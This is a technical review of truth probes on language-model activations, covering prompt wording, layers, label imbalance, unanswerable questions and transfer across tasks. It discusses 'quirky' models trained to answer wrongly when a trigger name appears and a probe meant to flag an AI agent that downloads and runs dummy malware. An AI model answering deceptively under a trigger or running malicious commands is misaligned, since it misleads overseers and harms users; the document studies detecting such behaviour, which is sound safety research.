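A researcher training a truth probe chooses the question's wording, the token and the layer to read activations from. These choices don't change the right answer, but they can change which feature is most prominent, and accuracy can change abruptly as a result. In the two-feature model, PCA's accuracy falls from 100% to 50% as soon as a new wording makes truth slightly weaker than the distractor.

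Wording can change a feature's strength because a language model's activations at the last token mostly serve to predict the next one. "Are cats mammals? Yes" could come from a biology exam or from a chat between strangers, and the surrounding text makes one source more likely. The next words depend heavily on whether the answer is right if the text is a marked exam, but may depend more on whether the speakers agree if it is a chat.

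### An instruction to avoid myths

Farquhar and colleagues compared three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each prompt gives a question and a proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is true or false. The default prompt adds nothing to this. The literal prompt begins with an instruction to take each question literally, research it "without falling prey to any common myths", and decline to comment unless certain. The professor prompt says that the same instruction was given to a Professor Smith. TruthfulQA's creators wrote this text and found that it improved models' written answers. Farquhar and colleagues copied it word for word because they wanted a prompt people might ordinarily use.

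On Chinchilla, the label-free probes were less accurate with the default prompt than with the other two, and the gap was largest for PCA and k-means. In plots of the first three principal components, true and false items didn't form visible clusters with the default prompt, but they separated a little more clearly with the others. The pattern was weaker on the T5 models. On T5-11B, the probes mostly scored at chance with every prompt. On T5-FLAN-XXL, k-means clearly did best with the professor prompt, but the differences between prompts were otherwise less systematic.

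Farquhar and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they argue that a method that detected knowledge would be unaffected by whether the prompt asks for a literal reading. The instruction is relevant to TruthfulQA, where many of the false answers are popular myths. A model trained on internet text might respond to the default prompt by computing what people usually say, and compute what is true only when the prompt warns against myths. In that case, the instruction put the truth into the activations, and the probes should have scored higher. Testing a supervised probe on new questions under each prompt could show whether the instruction did this or only made the truth more prominent. Farquhar and colleagues' supervised scores can't show this, because they are accuracies on training data.

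On either explanation, a researcher without labels wouldn't have known that the default prompt was the worse one. The CCS loss isn't a safe way to choose between prompts, since a probe for any other feature can have the same loss as a truth probe. Choosing the prompt that makes the model's own answers most accurate requires labels, and it assumes that the best prompt for the outputs is also the best for the activations.

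### Nine wordings of the same question

Burns and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, that CCS is less sensitive to prompts than the model's own answers are. They took or adapted between 8 and 13 prompts for each dataset from earlier work and measured the standard deviation of accuracy across them. Averaged over datasets and models, this was 3.2 percentage points for CCS and 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot prompting:

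| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 6.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| CCS | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| PCA on differences | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 4.1 |
| Supervised ceiling | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

CCS accuracy varied less across prompts than zero-shot accuracy on every model except T0, which was trained on most of the datasets. Still, the CCS standard deviation of 3.2 points isn't negligible. If the accuracies of nine prompts follow a normal distribution, the best and worst typically differ by about three standard deviations, which is nearly 10 points for CCS and 18 for zero-shot prompting.

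The probe's scores are steady across prompts partly because Burns and colleagues trained it on all the prompts for a dataset at once and normalised each prompt separately. The separate normalisation removes whatever a particular wording adds to every question, and the joint training favours a direction that works under all the wordings. The zero-shot answers were calibrated, which corrects a constant bias towards one answer, but they had no joint training across prompts. The choice of orientation may also have contributed. If a researcher picks the better orientation separately for each prompt, the spread of a useless probe's scores shrinks by about 40%, because scores below 50% become scores above it.

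Farquhar and colleagues trained on one prompt at a time, but this probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because they also tried multiple prompts on three of the older datasets and saw no major effect. Using a single prompt was slightly worse on BoolQ for Chinchilla and T5-11B, and slightly better on IMDb for Chinchilla.

The more likely reason is that the two experiments changed different things. Burns and colleagues reworded one request, such as asking whether a review is positive. The literal and professor prompts add an instruction about how to judge the answer, on a dataset where the popular answer and the true one often differ. A probe can be stable under rewording and still change when an instruction makes a different feature useful. Stability is also weak evidence that a probe has found truth, since a probe that had learned which answers are popular would also give similar results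 however the question was phrased.

### Sentences before the statement

Text before a statement can also change a probe's output, and sometimes it should. If a prompt says that four children are playing in water, the claim that the children are wet becomes more likely. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) measures how much probes respond to such premises, and whether they also respond to irrelevant text. It uses SNLI, which has sentences about pictures that the model can't see, and EntailmentBank, which has school science facts.

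For each claim they compared the probe's output with and without a relevant premise. The difference is the premise effect:

$$PE = p(\text{claim after premise}) - p(\text{claim alone})$$

They then replaced the premise with random characters or an unrelated sentence, and divided the resulting shift in the probe's output by the premise effect. A ratio of 0 means the irrelevant text did not change the output, and a ratio of 1 means it moved the output as far as the real premise did.

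One of their probes is a label-free relative of CCS, contrast-consistent reflection, which looks for a plane in which the two halves of each pair are mirror images. The figures below are for Llama-2-7b on EntailmentBank, at the layer where each probe was most accurate:

| Probe | Training texts | Accuracy | Ratio, random characters | Ratio, unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent reflection | Without premises | 63% | 1.04 | 1.22 |
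| | With premises | 87% | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression | Without premises | 93% | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| | With premises | 96% | 0.52 | 0.58 |

Training on texts with premises roughly halved the ratios, but even then irrelevant text had more than half the effect of a relevant premise. The high ratios for the label-free probe trained without premises may reflect small shifts, because its output barely changed with any added text. A supporting premise raised its average only from 0.49 to 0.55. Small shifts don't explain the result for logistic regression, whose average output rose from 0.50 to 0.78. Training with labels therefore doesn't remove this sensitivity to irrelevant text, and results for the larger Llama-2-13b weren't consistently better.

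The prompts also labelled some premises "incorrect". A model could represent such a premise as false because of the label, or represent it as it would without the label. Schouten and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-7B, one with further training on instructions. In the later layers, the probe's output depended more on the label in the instruction-trained version. They suggest that such training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even those it would otherwise represent as false. A probe on a chat model may therefore detect what follows from the prompt, not what the model would otherwise represent as true about the world.

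The model seems to use these directions when it reasons. When Schouten and colleagues shifted the activations of a premise in Llama-2-13b towards "false", the probe's output for a claim that followed from it dropped by up to about ten percentage points. This makes the effect of context harder to dismiss as noise that a better probe would filter out.

### Words after the answer

The probes in the 2022 experiments read the last token of the answer. Real text usually continues past the answer, so Roger tested the effect of adding text after it, using GPT-J and the encoder of UnifiedQA. The added text was a full stop, a confirmation ("That's right!") or a request for a grade ("Mark for this question:").

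On UnifiedQA, none of these suffixes affected the accuracy of CCS. On GPT-J's last layer, the full stop made no difference, but the confirmation and the request for a grade made CCS much less accurate. Eight layers earlier, the suffixes reduced accuracy less, and accuracy without a suffix was about the same as at the last layer.

Roger tentatively suggests that a next-word predictor builds abstract features in its middle layers and then uses them to predict the next token. The last layer feeds directly into the scores for that token, so features that don't help predict it can fade by then. After "That's right!", for instance, the next words may depend little on whether the answer really was right. UnifiedQA's encoder differs because its last layer passes information to a decoder, which then generates the answer.

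Two details don't fit this account neatly. First, a supervised probe still did well on GPT-J's last layer after the suffixes were added, so the activations must still have contained information about truth. Perhaps that information only became less prominent, which would hurt CCS much more than logistic regression. Second, one suffix asked for a grade, which should depend on whether the answer is right.

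Token position matters in other models too. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS on Llama-2-7b at the answer word and at the full stop after it, and the better position depended on the dataset. On SNLI, average accuracy was 71% at the answer word and 85% at the full stop, while on COPA it was 59% and 48%. PCA had a more serious problem at the full stop, where its leading component did not capture truth on three easy datasets. Schouten and Bloem note that the intended contrast is especially likely to be the first principal component at the answer word, the only word that differs between the two halves of a contrast pair. At the full stop, both halves have the same token, so the contrast is present only in what the model has carried over from earlier words.

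### Choosing a layer

Burns and colleagues used the last layer for their main results, mostly for simplicity. On T5 and UnifiedQA, they found that middle layers worked better than the last layers. The difference matters most when the prompt is misleading. With a prefix of wrong answers, UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8% on the encoder but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on the decoder, so the probe's apparent robustness depended on which part of the model it read. Without the prefix, the two locations were only about one point apart, so a researcher could not have predicted the decoder's drop from those scores.

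CCS accuracy also varied considerably between layers of the Llama models in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. The paper reports CCS scores from the best layer for each task, so a researcher who didn't know which layer was best should expect lower scores.

Farquhar and colleagues found Chinchilla less sensitive to the choice of layer. They mostly used layer 30 of 80, and other layers often gave similar results. But when the prompt included Alice's opinion, the probes followed her view at every layer the researchers tried. Similarly, Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe scored above chance while ignoring the premises. Moving to another layer can help when the current one represents truth only weakly, but it doesn't reliably get rid of a competing feature.

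Choosing a layer without labels requires a measurable quantity that correlates with accuracy. The CCS loss is the obvious candidate. Burns and colleagues used it to choose between the encoder and the decoder, picking whichever generally had the lower loss. But a probe can get a low loss by being confident and consistent about any feature, and Fry and colleagues found on UnifiedQA that more confident probes can be less accurate. Schouten and Bloem's eigenvalues could show that a single feature stands out at some layer, but not that the feature is truth.

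A common rule for choosing the layer uses labels. EleutherAI, a research group, took activations from the "earliest informative layer", as defined in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and Belrose, 2023). This is the first layer whose AUROC minus 0.5 is at least 95% of the highest such value across all layers. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, for example, the rule picks the first layer that reaches 0.88. A researcher can choose the layer with labels from easy questions and then use it for hard ones. This works only if the truth is readable at the same depth in both cases, and Roger found that a suffix of a few words can change which layer works best.

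CCS has had particular trouble with next-word predictors such as GPT-J. Bashkansky and colleagues investigated why and improved CCS on such models by replicating earlier work by Belrose and Mallen. They also studied the effect of including several examples in the prompt and added early-exit baselines, which turn an intermediate layer's activations into a prediction, as if the model had stopped there. These baselines help check the choice of layer. If the early exit is as accurate as CCS at the same layer, the probe adds nothing beyond the layer's own prediction.

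### Requiring the same verdict for every paraphrase

One response to prompt sensitivity is to train the probe to give all paraphrases of a statement about the same score, since paraphrasing a statement shouldn't change whether it is true. The EleutherAI team did this in VINC, a label-free extension of PCA on differences, and VINC-S, which can also use labels. The letters stand for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision.

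The method starts with several paraphrases of each statement and of its negation, and averages the activations within each group of paraphrases. It then looks for the direction $w$ of length one that maximises

$$w^\top\big[\,\alpha A_{\text{var}} + \beta A_{\text{inv}} + \gamma A_{\text{neg}} + \delta A_{\text{sup}}\,\big]\,w$$

The four matrices reward different properties of the direction:

- $A_{\text{var}}$ rewards scores that vary widely from one statement to another.
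- $A_{\text{inv}}$ penalises scores that vary between paraphrases of one statement.
- $A_{\text{neg}}$ rewards a statement and its negation for having scores that move in opposite directions.
- $A_{\text{sup}}$ rewards a large gap between the average true statement and the average false one, and is the only term that needs labels.

The weights $\alpha$ to $\delta$ set how much each term counts. Setting the variance and negation weights equal and the others to zero gives PCA on differences again. The best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and the team used labelled examples to choose its sign.

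Suppose one direction gives three paraphrases of "cats are mammals" the scores 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and another gives them 0.5, 2.0 and 3.5. Both average 2.0, but the variance between paraphrases is 0.01 for the first and 2.25 for the second, so the invariance term strongly favours the first. However, the term can't rule out features that stay the same under rewording. For example, a popular myth is equally popular however it is phrased, and a professor's opinion stated before a question stays the same when the question is paraphrased.

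EleutherAI tested VINC-S on the "quirky" models of Mallen and Belrose, which are further trained to give systematically wrong answers when the prompt contains the name "Bob". In EleutherAI's version, the models answer truthfully when the prompt contains "Alice". The team trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on harder questions with "Bob", over 12 tasks. A good score would mean that the probe identifies the right answer while the model gives a wrong one.

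The gains were small. Averaged over all layers, with a uniform template around the paraphrases, the best settings had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for the supervision term alone (the difference between the average true and false activations) and 0.611 for the PCA-like setting. The comparison slightly favours the best settings because they were selected from a search over many combinations of weights.

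The team had suspected that variance would be useless, because there is no principled reason for truth to vary a lot, but it turned out to be important in the search. Paraphrase invariance was at most slightly useful, and negation consistency made results worse when they averaged over all layers. In Schouten and Bloem's results, by contrast, consistency made an otherwise failing probe work at the full stop after the answer. The quirky test may favour variance, since it trains the probes on prompts where the model answers truthfully and truth is likely to be prominent. The test also puts the probes at a disadvantage, because they read the answer token, whereas the models' extra training had concerned the last token before the answer. The activations therefore came from a position where the models' behaviour was less familiar.

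EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful" because no method generalised predictably better than the others. The team also cited work on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, that found no benefit from paraphrase invariance. They still thought paraphrase invariance was worth trying again on more capable models, which are more likely to treat two phrasings of a claim as the same claim.

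## What unequal labels and unanswerable questions do to the probe

CCS and PCA on differences work best when about half of the training questions have the answer "Yes" and every question has a right answer. Burns and colleagues used labels to balance the answers in their 2022 experiments. A researcher without labels can't do that, and may not know how uneven the answers are.

The labels are bound to be very uneven for some purposes. Angsten and Hays (2023), in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, give the example of asking whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic for humanity, to which the answer should nearly always be "No". Only the answers are imbalanced, since every contrast pair still contains one true and one false statement.

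### What mean normalisation takes away

If most of the right answers are "Yes", most of the "Yes" halves are true. Mean normalisation subtracts their average to remove the effect of the answer word, so it also removes some of the truth signal.

A small model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how much. Place true statements at +1 and false ones at −1 along the truth direction, and let $\pi$ be the share of questions whose right answer is "Yes" (a share here, not the number 3.14). The averages of the two groups are

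$$\mu^+ = \pi - (1-\pi) = 2\pi - 1, \qquad \mu^- = 1 - 2\pi$$

When the answer is "Yes", subtracting these moves the "Yes" half from 1 to $2(1-\pi)$ and the "No" half from −1 to $-2(1-\pi)$. When the answer is "No", the halves end up at $-2\pi$ and $2\pi$. The difference within a pair is therefore

$$c = \begin{cases} 4(1-\pi) & \text{if the answer is "Yes"} \\ -4\pi & \text{if the answer is "No"} \end{cases}$$

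With balanced answers these are 2 and −2. At $\pi = 0.9$ they are 0.4 and −3.6, so the common kind of question lies close to the boundary at zero and the rare kind lies far from it. Suppose the differences also contain normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The accuracy of a probe that reads exactly the truth direction is then

$$\pi\,\Phi\big(4(1-\pi)\big) + (1-\pi)\,\Phi(4\pi)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. This is 98% with balanced answers, 69% at $\pi = 0.9$ and 50% at $\pi = 1$.

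At $\pi = 0.9$, nearly all the mistakes are on questions with the common answer. The model is symmetric, so the same would happen with the question about catastrophic plans if 90% of the plans were harmless. The probe would catch almost every dangerous plan but also flag 34% of the harmless ones, so about three quarters of the flagged plans would be harmless.

Mean normalisation shifts every difference by the same amount, $4\pi - 2$, so it doesn't change their order. For a fixed direction, the AUROC on a test set with both kinds of answer stays at 0.998 whatever the balance in training, and moving the threshold would restore the lost accuracy. But a label-free method has to find the direction first, and uneven answers make that harder. Leaving out the noise, the variance of the differences along the truth direction is

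$$\pi\,[4(1-\pi)]^2 + (1-\pi)\,[4\pi]^2 = 16\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

In the earlier two-feature model, truth had a variance of 4 and the distractor had a variance of 3.24, so PCA selected truth. If the distractor stays balanced and unrelated to the answers, its variance exceeds that of truth once $\pi$ passes about 0.72. PCA then ranks the questions by the distractor, and its AUROC drops to about 0.5.

| Share of "Yes" answers | Accuracy of the truth direction | Variance along truth | Direction PCA finds |
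|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 4.00 | Truth |
| 70% | 92% | 3.36 | Truth |
| 80% | 83% | 2.56 | Distractor |
| 90% | 69% | 1.44 | Distractor |
| 99% | 52% | 0.16 | Distractor |
| 100% | 50% | 0 | Distractor |

CCS should also do worse because, as Schouten and Bloem point out, its confidence loss favours high-variance directions even when the feature the pairs were meant to isolate isn't prominent. Their eigenvalue method selects a direction along which the scores of a pair's two halves have a strongly negative product. Along the truth direction this product averages $-4\pi(1-\pi)$, which shrinks in the same proportion as the variance, so in this model the eigenvalue method switches to the distractor at the same point as PCA.

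A more thorough normalisation wouldn't help. EleutherAI used LEACE, a procedure that erases all linear information about which half of a pair an activation comes from. If every right answer is "Yes", the "Yes" half is always the true one, so LEACE would also erase all linear information about truth from the training data.

### Film reviews and mathematics with uneven answers

Angsten and Hays noticed the problem while trying to replicate the 2022 results. They took some of the same models and datasets and made the labels uneven by removing questions with one of the two answers. On IMDb film reviews, CCS performed considerably worse once the balance reached 20/80. On RTE, the decline was milder and became considerable only at 10/90. They report that CCS was surprisingly robust on some of the datasets.

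On IMDb, both accuracy and AUROC fell. A uniform shift in the scores would have lowered only the accuracy, so CCS had probably found a worse direction, as one would expect if truth had become less prominent. Some of the decline may also have come from having less training data, if leaving out questions made the training set smaller.

Uneven answers can't explain all of the low scores on standard tasks, because CCS did poorly on GPT-J even with balanced answers.

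Canavan and colleagues tested probes on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Each item gave one worked solution, and the probe had to judge whether it was correct. The researchers varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%, then measured how well each method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones in the test set. Compared with training on a balanced set, CCS and PCA did much worse after training on only correct solutions, but about as well or better after training on only incorrect ones.

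The small model predicts equal harm in both cases because the variance along truth is zero at both $\pi = 0$ and $\pi = 1$. Canavan and colleagues call the result surprising and don't explain it.

One possible reason is that the labels differ from the language model's own judgements. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) criticises research on truth probes for assuming that human labels match the knowledge stored in a model. In the mathematics test, Llama 3.1 8B had to judge each solution without writing out any reasoning, so it may well have judged some wrong solutions to be right.

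Suppose the model accepted 30% of the incorrect solutions and rejected 5% of the correct ones. If the activations follow the model's judgments, a training set of only incorrect solutions is a 30/70 mix of accepted and rejected solutions, with a variance of 3.36 along the direction for those judgments. A training set of only correct solutions is a 95/5 mix, with a variance of 0.76. That would explain why training on only correct solutions is so much worse. It wouldn't explain why training on only incorrect ones might beat a balanced set, which would have a variance of 3.75 here. To test the idea, a researcher could check whether a supervised probe's scores are more mixed for incorrect solutions than for correct ones.

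Another possible reason is that models don't encode falsehood as the exact opposite of truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used labels to train separate probes for true statements, false statements and statements that are neither, on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. If truth and falsehood lay on a single axis, the "true" and "false" directions would have a cosine similarity close to −1. The measured similarities were further from −1, especially for the method that transferred best to new topics. Incorrect solutions might therefore vary along a falsehood direction on which correct solutions hardly vary, and a label-free method could detect that variation.

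This is only suggestive, because the experiments used simple statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words, and didn't vary the label balance. The "neither" statements may also lie off the line between the true and the false ones. If so, the direction that separates true statements from the rest won't be the exact opposite of the one that separates false statements from the rest, even if true and false statements differ along only one line. The asymmetry in the mathematics results remains unexplained.

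### Finding malicious commands among safe ones

Recognising malicious shell commands is closer to how people might use a label-free probe, because most available examples would be safe. In the malicious sequences, an AI agent downloads a dummy malware file and runs it on the tenth step. Canavan and colleagues trained on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. When 99% or 100% were safe, no method that learned from the skewed training set had an AUROC above 0.75 on either the 8-billion- or 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

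In the small model, truth keeps only 4% of its variance when 99% of the answers are the same, so poor results are unsurprising. But Canavan and colleagues found that the label-free methods did badly even when half of the training sequences were safe, so imbalance wasn't the only cause.

The dataset also contains a shortcut. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the commands, but a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones. A probe that recognised only the weaker model's commands would rank a safe sequence above a malicious one 58% of the time and tie them the other 42%, giving an AUROC of $0.58 + 0.42/2 = 0.79$. The methods trained on skewed data scored below that.

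These results are also weak evidence against one explanation for the mathematics result, that a training set with only negative answers is harmless. The right answer to "Is this sequence suspicious?" is "No" for every safe sequence, just as the right verdict on every incorrect solution is negative, yet training on only safe sequences worked poorly. The evidence is weak because the command task was hard even with balanced data. Training on only malicious sequences would be more informative, since malicious commands, like incorrect solutions, are the faulty examples in their task.

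### Balancing the answers without labels

Canavan and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, guessing the labels with a weak classifier, such as the model's own zero-shot answers, and resampling the training set to balance the guesses. This may not help much when the answers are very uneven. Suppose 90% of the answers are "Yes" and the guesses are right 80% of the time on both "Yes" and "No" questions. Then 69% of the questions guessed to be "No" are really "Yes". Drawing equal numbers from the two guessed groups lowers the share of "Yes" answers only from 90% to 83%, which is still beyond the point where the distractor overtakes truth in the small model. The guesses may also follow a distractor, in which case resampling balances the distractor instead of the truth.

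Comparisons are easier to balance. If the claim is that the first of two solutions is more correct than the second, a researcher can randomize the order of each pair, and about half the claims will be true however many correct solutions the dataset contains. This only works if one solution in each pair is better than the other. When most solutions are correct, most pairs will contain two correct ones, and the question of which is more correct has no right answer.

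### Mathematics mixed with political values

Unanswerable questions are a problem for CCS because its objective penalizes uncertainty. A probe that outputs 0.5 for both halves of a pair has a loss of 0.25 on that pair. If half of the training questions had no right answer, a probe that classified the answerable half perfectly and output 0.5 for the rest would have an average loss of 0.125. A probe that confidently divided all the questions into two groups by some irrelevant feature could get close to zero, so minimizing the CCS loss favors the second probe.

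Unanswerable questions also affect PCA, even though it has no confidence loss, because they reduce the variance along the truth direction. In the small model, if a share $q$ of the questions contributes nothing along that direction and the rest have balanced answers, the variance is $4(1-q)$. Once $q$ passes 19%, this falls below the distractor's variance of 3.24, and the distractor becomes the top principal component.

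To test how methods handle such questions, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political value claims from a collection of typically liberal and typically conservative statements. GPT-4o mini rewrote the claims as answers to questions such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms, so that none could be objectively right or wrong. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect solutions very low ones, and political claims intermediate ones.

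The AUROC on the mathematics items alone can't show whether a method does this, because it ignores the political claims. Canavan and colleagues therefore added a second measure, relative confidence. Let $G$ be the scores on GSM8K and $P$ the scores on the political claims, with means $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$, and let $X$ be an equal mixture of the two:

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}$$

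$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = \tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G) + \tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a method scores half of the mathematics items +2 and half −2, so that $\operatorname{Var}(G) = 4$ and $\mu_G = 0$. Its relative confidence then depends on the political scores:

- If half of them are +0.5 and half −0.5, $\operatorname{Var}(P)$ is 0.25 and the relative confidence is $2/2.125$, or 94%.
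- If half are +2 and half −2, the method is as confident about values as about arithmetic, and the relative confidence is 50%.

A probe that sorts items by subject has a far lower relative confidence. If its mathematics scores are split equally between 1.5 and 2.5, and its political scores between −1.5 and −2.5, the variance within each subject is 0.25 but the means are 4 apart. The relative confidence is $0.125/4.25$, or about 3%.

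On Llama 3.1 70B, some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics items. Yet every label-free method, and every method trained on an easier labelled task, had a relative confidence below 60%. Even at 60%, if the two sets of scores had equal means, the political scores would have two-thirds the variance of the mathematics scores.

The methods scored low for different reasons. CCS separated the items by source dataset, putting mathematics on one side and politics on the other. Bootstrapped prompting, which uses the model's own answers as examples for the next round, ranked the mathematics solutions well but classified all the liberal claims as correct. This second failure is harder to notice because the answers look like ordinary factual judgments.

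Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing arithmetic with politics is unrealistic and that the two differ so much that some methods could easily separate them by source. In a real dataset, the unanswerable questions might resemble the answerable ones much more closely. Source might then be a weaker distractor for CCS, but the CCS loss would still penalize outputs near 0.5.

A supervised probe did well on the mixture, but it was trained with both the right answers for the mathematics and a target of 0.5 for the political claims. Its success shows that the activations distinguish political claims from mathematics, but not that the model is uncertain about the political claims. A model may represent some value claims much as it represents facts, perhaps because most of its training text endorses them. A confident score on those claims would then be an accurate reading of the model, not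 an error by the probe.

Training a probe with labels doesn't solve the problem if the only labels are true and false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this with statements about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They trained three kinds of probe on labelled true and false statements, then added conformal prediction, a procedure that returns a set of plausible labels rather than just one. They counted a statement as "neither" unless its set contained exactly one label. The probes still often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false.

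Probes trained on all three kinds of statement did much better. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models encode a third signal distinct from truth and falsehood, but they say their invented statements need checking against more natural cases of missing knowledge. Their probes may also have partly learned to recognise made-up names.

### A probe that can answer "uncertain"

*Does It Know?* (2023) had already proposed a label-free version of the three-way probe, Uncertainty-detecting CCS (UCCS), which classifies a statement as true, false or uncertain. UCCS can serve as a selective classifier, which judges only some of the statements it is given. Setting aside the statements it classified as uncertain improved accuracy on the rest across a range of models and tasks.

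This is some evidence that the probe's uncertainty is related to truth. If a probe had learned a feature with no connection to truth, it would be right about half the time even on its most confident classifications, so setting aside the others wouldn't improve its accuracy. How useful the improvement is depends on how many statements have to be set aside to get it.

Canavan and colleagues didn't include UCCS in their comparison, and their mixture of mathematics and politics might have been too easy a test for it, because a three-way probe could pass by labelling political statements "uncertain". *Does It Know?* offers a dataset that makes this kind of shortcut harder, Temporally Measured Events (TYMES), which contains dated true and falsified facts from several years of news articles. Researchers can use the dates to pick out events that happened after a model's training data ends. Facts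 from before and after that point are likely to cover similar subjects in similar language, so the probe can't easily separate them by topic. Some falsified events may still be implausible enough for a model to classify as false without training on the news, and for those "false" would be a better label than "uncertain".

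## Whether truth looks the same inside the model from task to task

A probe can find truth on one task and still score near chance on another, because a language model may represent truth along a different direction in activation space for each task. If the direction changes between questions with known answers and questions without them, a label-free probe's good score on the first set is little evidence that it will find truth on the second.

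How much accuracy the probe loses depends on the angle between its direction and the task's own truth direction. In an invented example, true statements lie at +2 and false ones at −2 along the task's truth direction, with normal noise of standard deviation 1. A probe whose direction has a cosine similarity of $c$ with the truth direction is then right with probability $\Phi(2c)$, which is 98% at $c = 1$, 84% at 0.5, 66% at 0.2 and 50% at 0, a right angle. If $c$ is negative, the probe does worse than chance because it calls most true statements false.

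### Probes that work on other datasets

Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each of their ten datasets and tested it on all the others. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across datasets, slightly more than the 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. The Amazon probes were trained only on pairs ending in words like "positive" and "negative", yet they also worked on yes-no questions, so they hadn't just learned which answer word was usually right. Burns and colleagues suggest that Amazon works well for training because the true and false halves of a pair differ more clearly on easy tasks.

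Burns and colleagues chose the better orientation on each test set, so these figures don't show whether a direction keeps its meaning from task to task or reverses it. This weakness matters more here than it did within a single task.

Roger trained a single CCS probe on all the datasets that a model could solve, and it was about as accurate as separate probes for each dataset. This is weaker evidence for a shared direction than it seems. If ten tasks had truth directions at right angles to one another, a probe could use their sum, which would have a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, with each. That probe would be 74% accurate in the example above, and 94% accurate if the true and false statements lay at +5 and −5 instead. Transfer to a dataset that the probe has never seen is better evidence, since the probe can't have added that dataset's direction.

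Supervised probes can pass this harder test. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) describes experiments in which Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on labelled true and false statements. Probes trained on both ordinary and negated statements about one topic worked on other topics and on new types of statement.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares some of Marks and Tegmark's scores with those of a classifier that uses only the wording of the statements. After training on comparisons between numbers, the wording classifier was 49% accurate on Spanish–English translations, while Marks and Tegmark's probes were 97% accurate for models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. The two tasks share almost no vocabulary, so this is good evidence that something about truth carries over from one to the other.

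In the same comparison, when the probe was trained only on "larger than" statements and tested only on "smaller than" statements, it was 7% accurate on the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% accurate on the larger one. The wording classifier got every statement wrong. It had probably learned which number should come first, a rule that gives the wrong answer once "larger" becomes "smaller", and the probe on the smaller model may have learned something similar. Under the scoring that Burns and colleagues used, that probe's 7% would have counted as 93%.

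### Probes that don't

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that there is no universal truth direction. They used seven datasets: three of factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), one of reading comprehension, one of biology and two of mathematics. A language model answered the questions in its own words, and another model judged the answers against a reference. They then trained logistic regression on the activations at the end of each answer to predict whether the answer was correct. Their main results are for Qwen 2.5 7B, and the results for two other models were similar.

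Probes for the three factual datasets worked on one another's questions. AUROC fell sharply for most other combinations, and the biology and mathematics probes were isolated from the rest. The probes' directions showed the same grouping, with cosine similarity above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions but below 0.5 for most pairs of tasks. Across all pairs, cosine similarity correlated with how well the probes transferred at 0.59, so it accounted for about a third of the variation.

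Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes. Most of a sparse probe's weights are exactly zero, so the remaining weights show which of the 3,584 entries in the activations it relies on. The overlap between the entries used by two tasks' probes was above 30% when the probes transferred to each other's tasks, and below 15% for most other pairs.

Training on more tasks didn't help much. Probes trained on six of the datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it. Even the best weighted combination of the six other probes, found using labels from the seventh task, did worse than that task's own probe. A probe trained on all seven datasets together did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes, and only slightly worse than each separate probe did on its own task. This is what one would expect if the tasks had nearly separate directions, and it shows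 how a joint probe like Roger's could work without a shared direction.

"Orthogonal" is still too strong a word for these results. Two random directions in a 3,584-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a similarity of 0.3 would almost certainly not be a coincidence, but it would be too low for a probe to transfer well between tasks.

The angle between two supervised probes can also be misleading, because logistic regression uses its weights partly to cancel noise. Suppose the model encodes truth identically on two tasks, in the first entry of a two-entry vector. True statements average $(1, 0)$ and false ones $(-1, 0)$, and each entry has noise of standard deviation 1. On task A the noise in the two entries has a correlation of 0.8, and on task B a correlation of −0.8. The best weights are then

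$$w_A = (1,\ -0.8), \qquad w_B = (1,\ 0.8)$$

The probes for tasks A and B have a cosine similarity of only 0.22. The task A probe is 95% accurate on its own task but 72% accurate on task B, even though truth lies along the same direction in both. A probe that used the difference between the average true and false activations would be 84% accurate on both tasks. Sparse probes have a related problem, because when several entries contain much the same information, which of them keeps a non-zero weight is partly arbitrary. Comparing two sparse probes trained on separate halves of one dataset would show how much overlap to expect when the task is the same.

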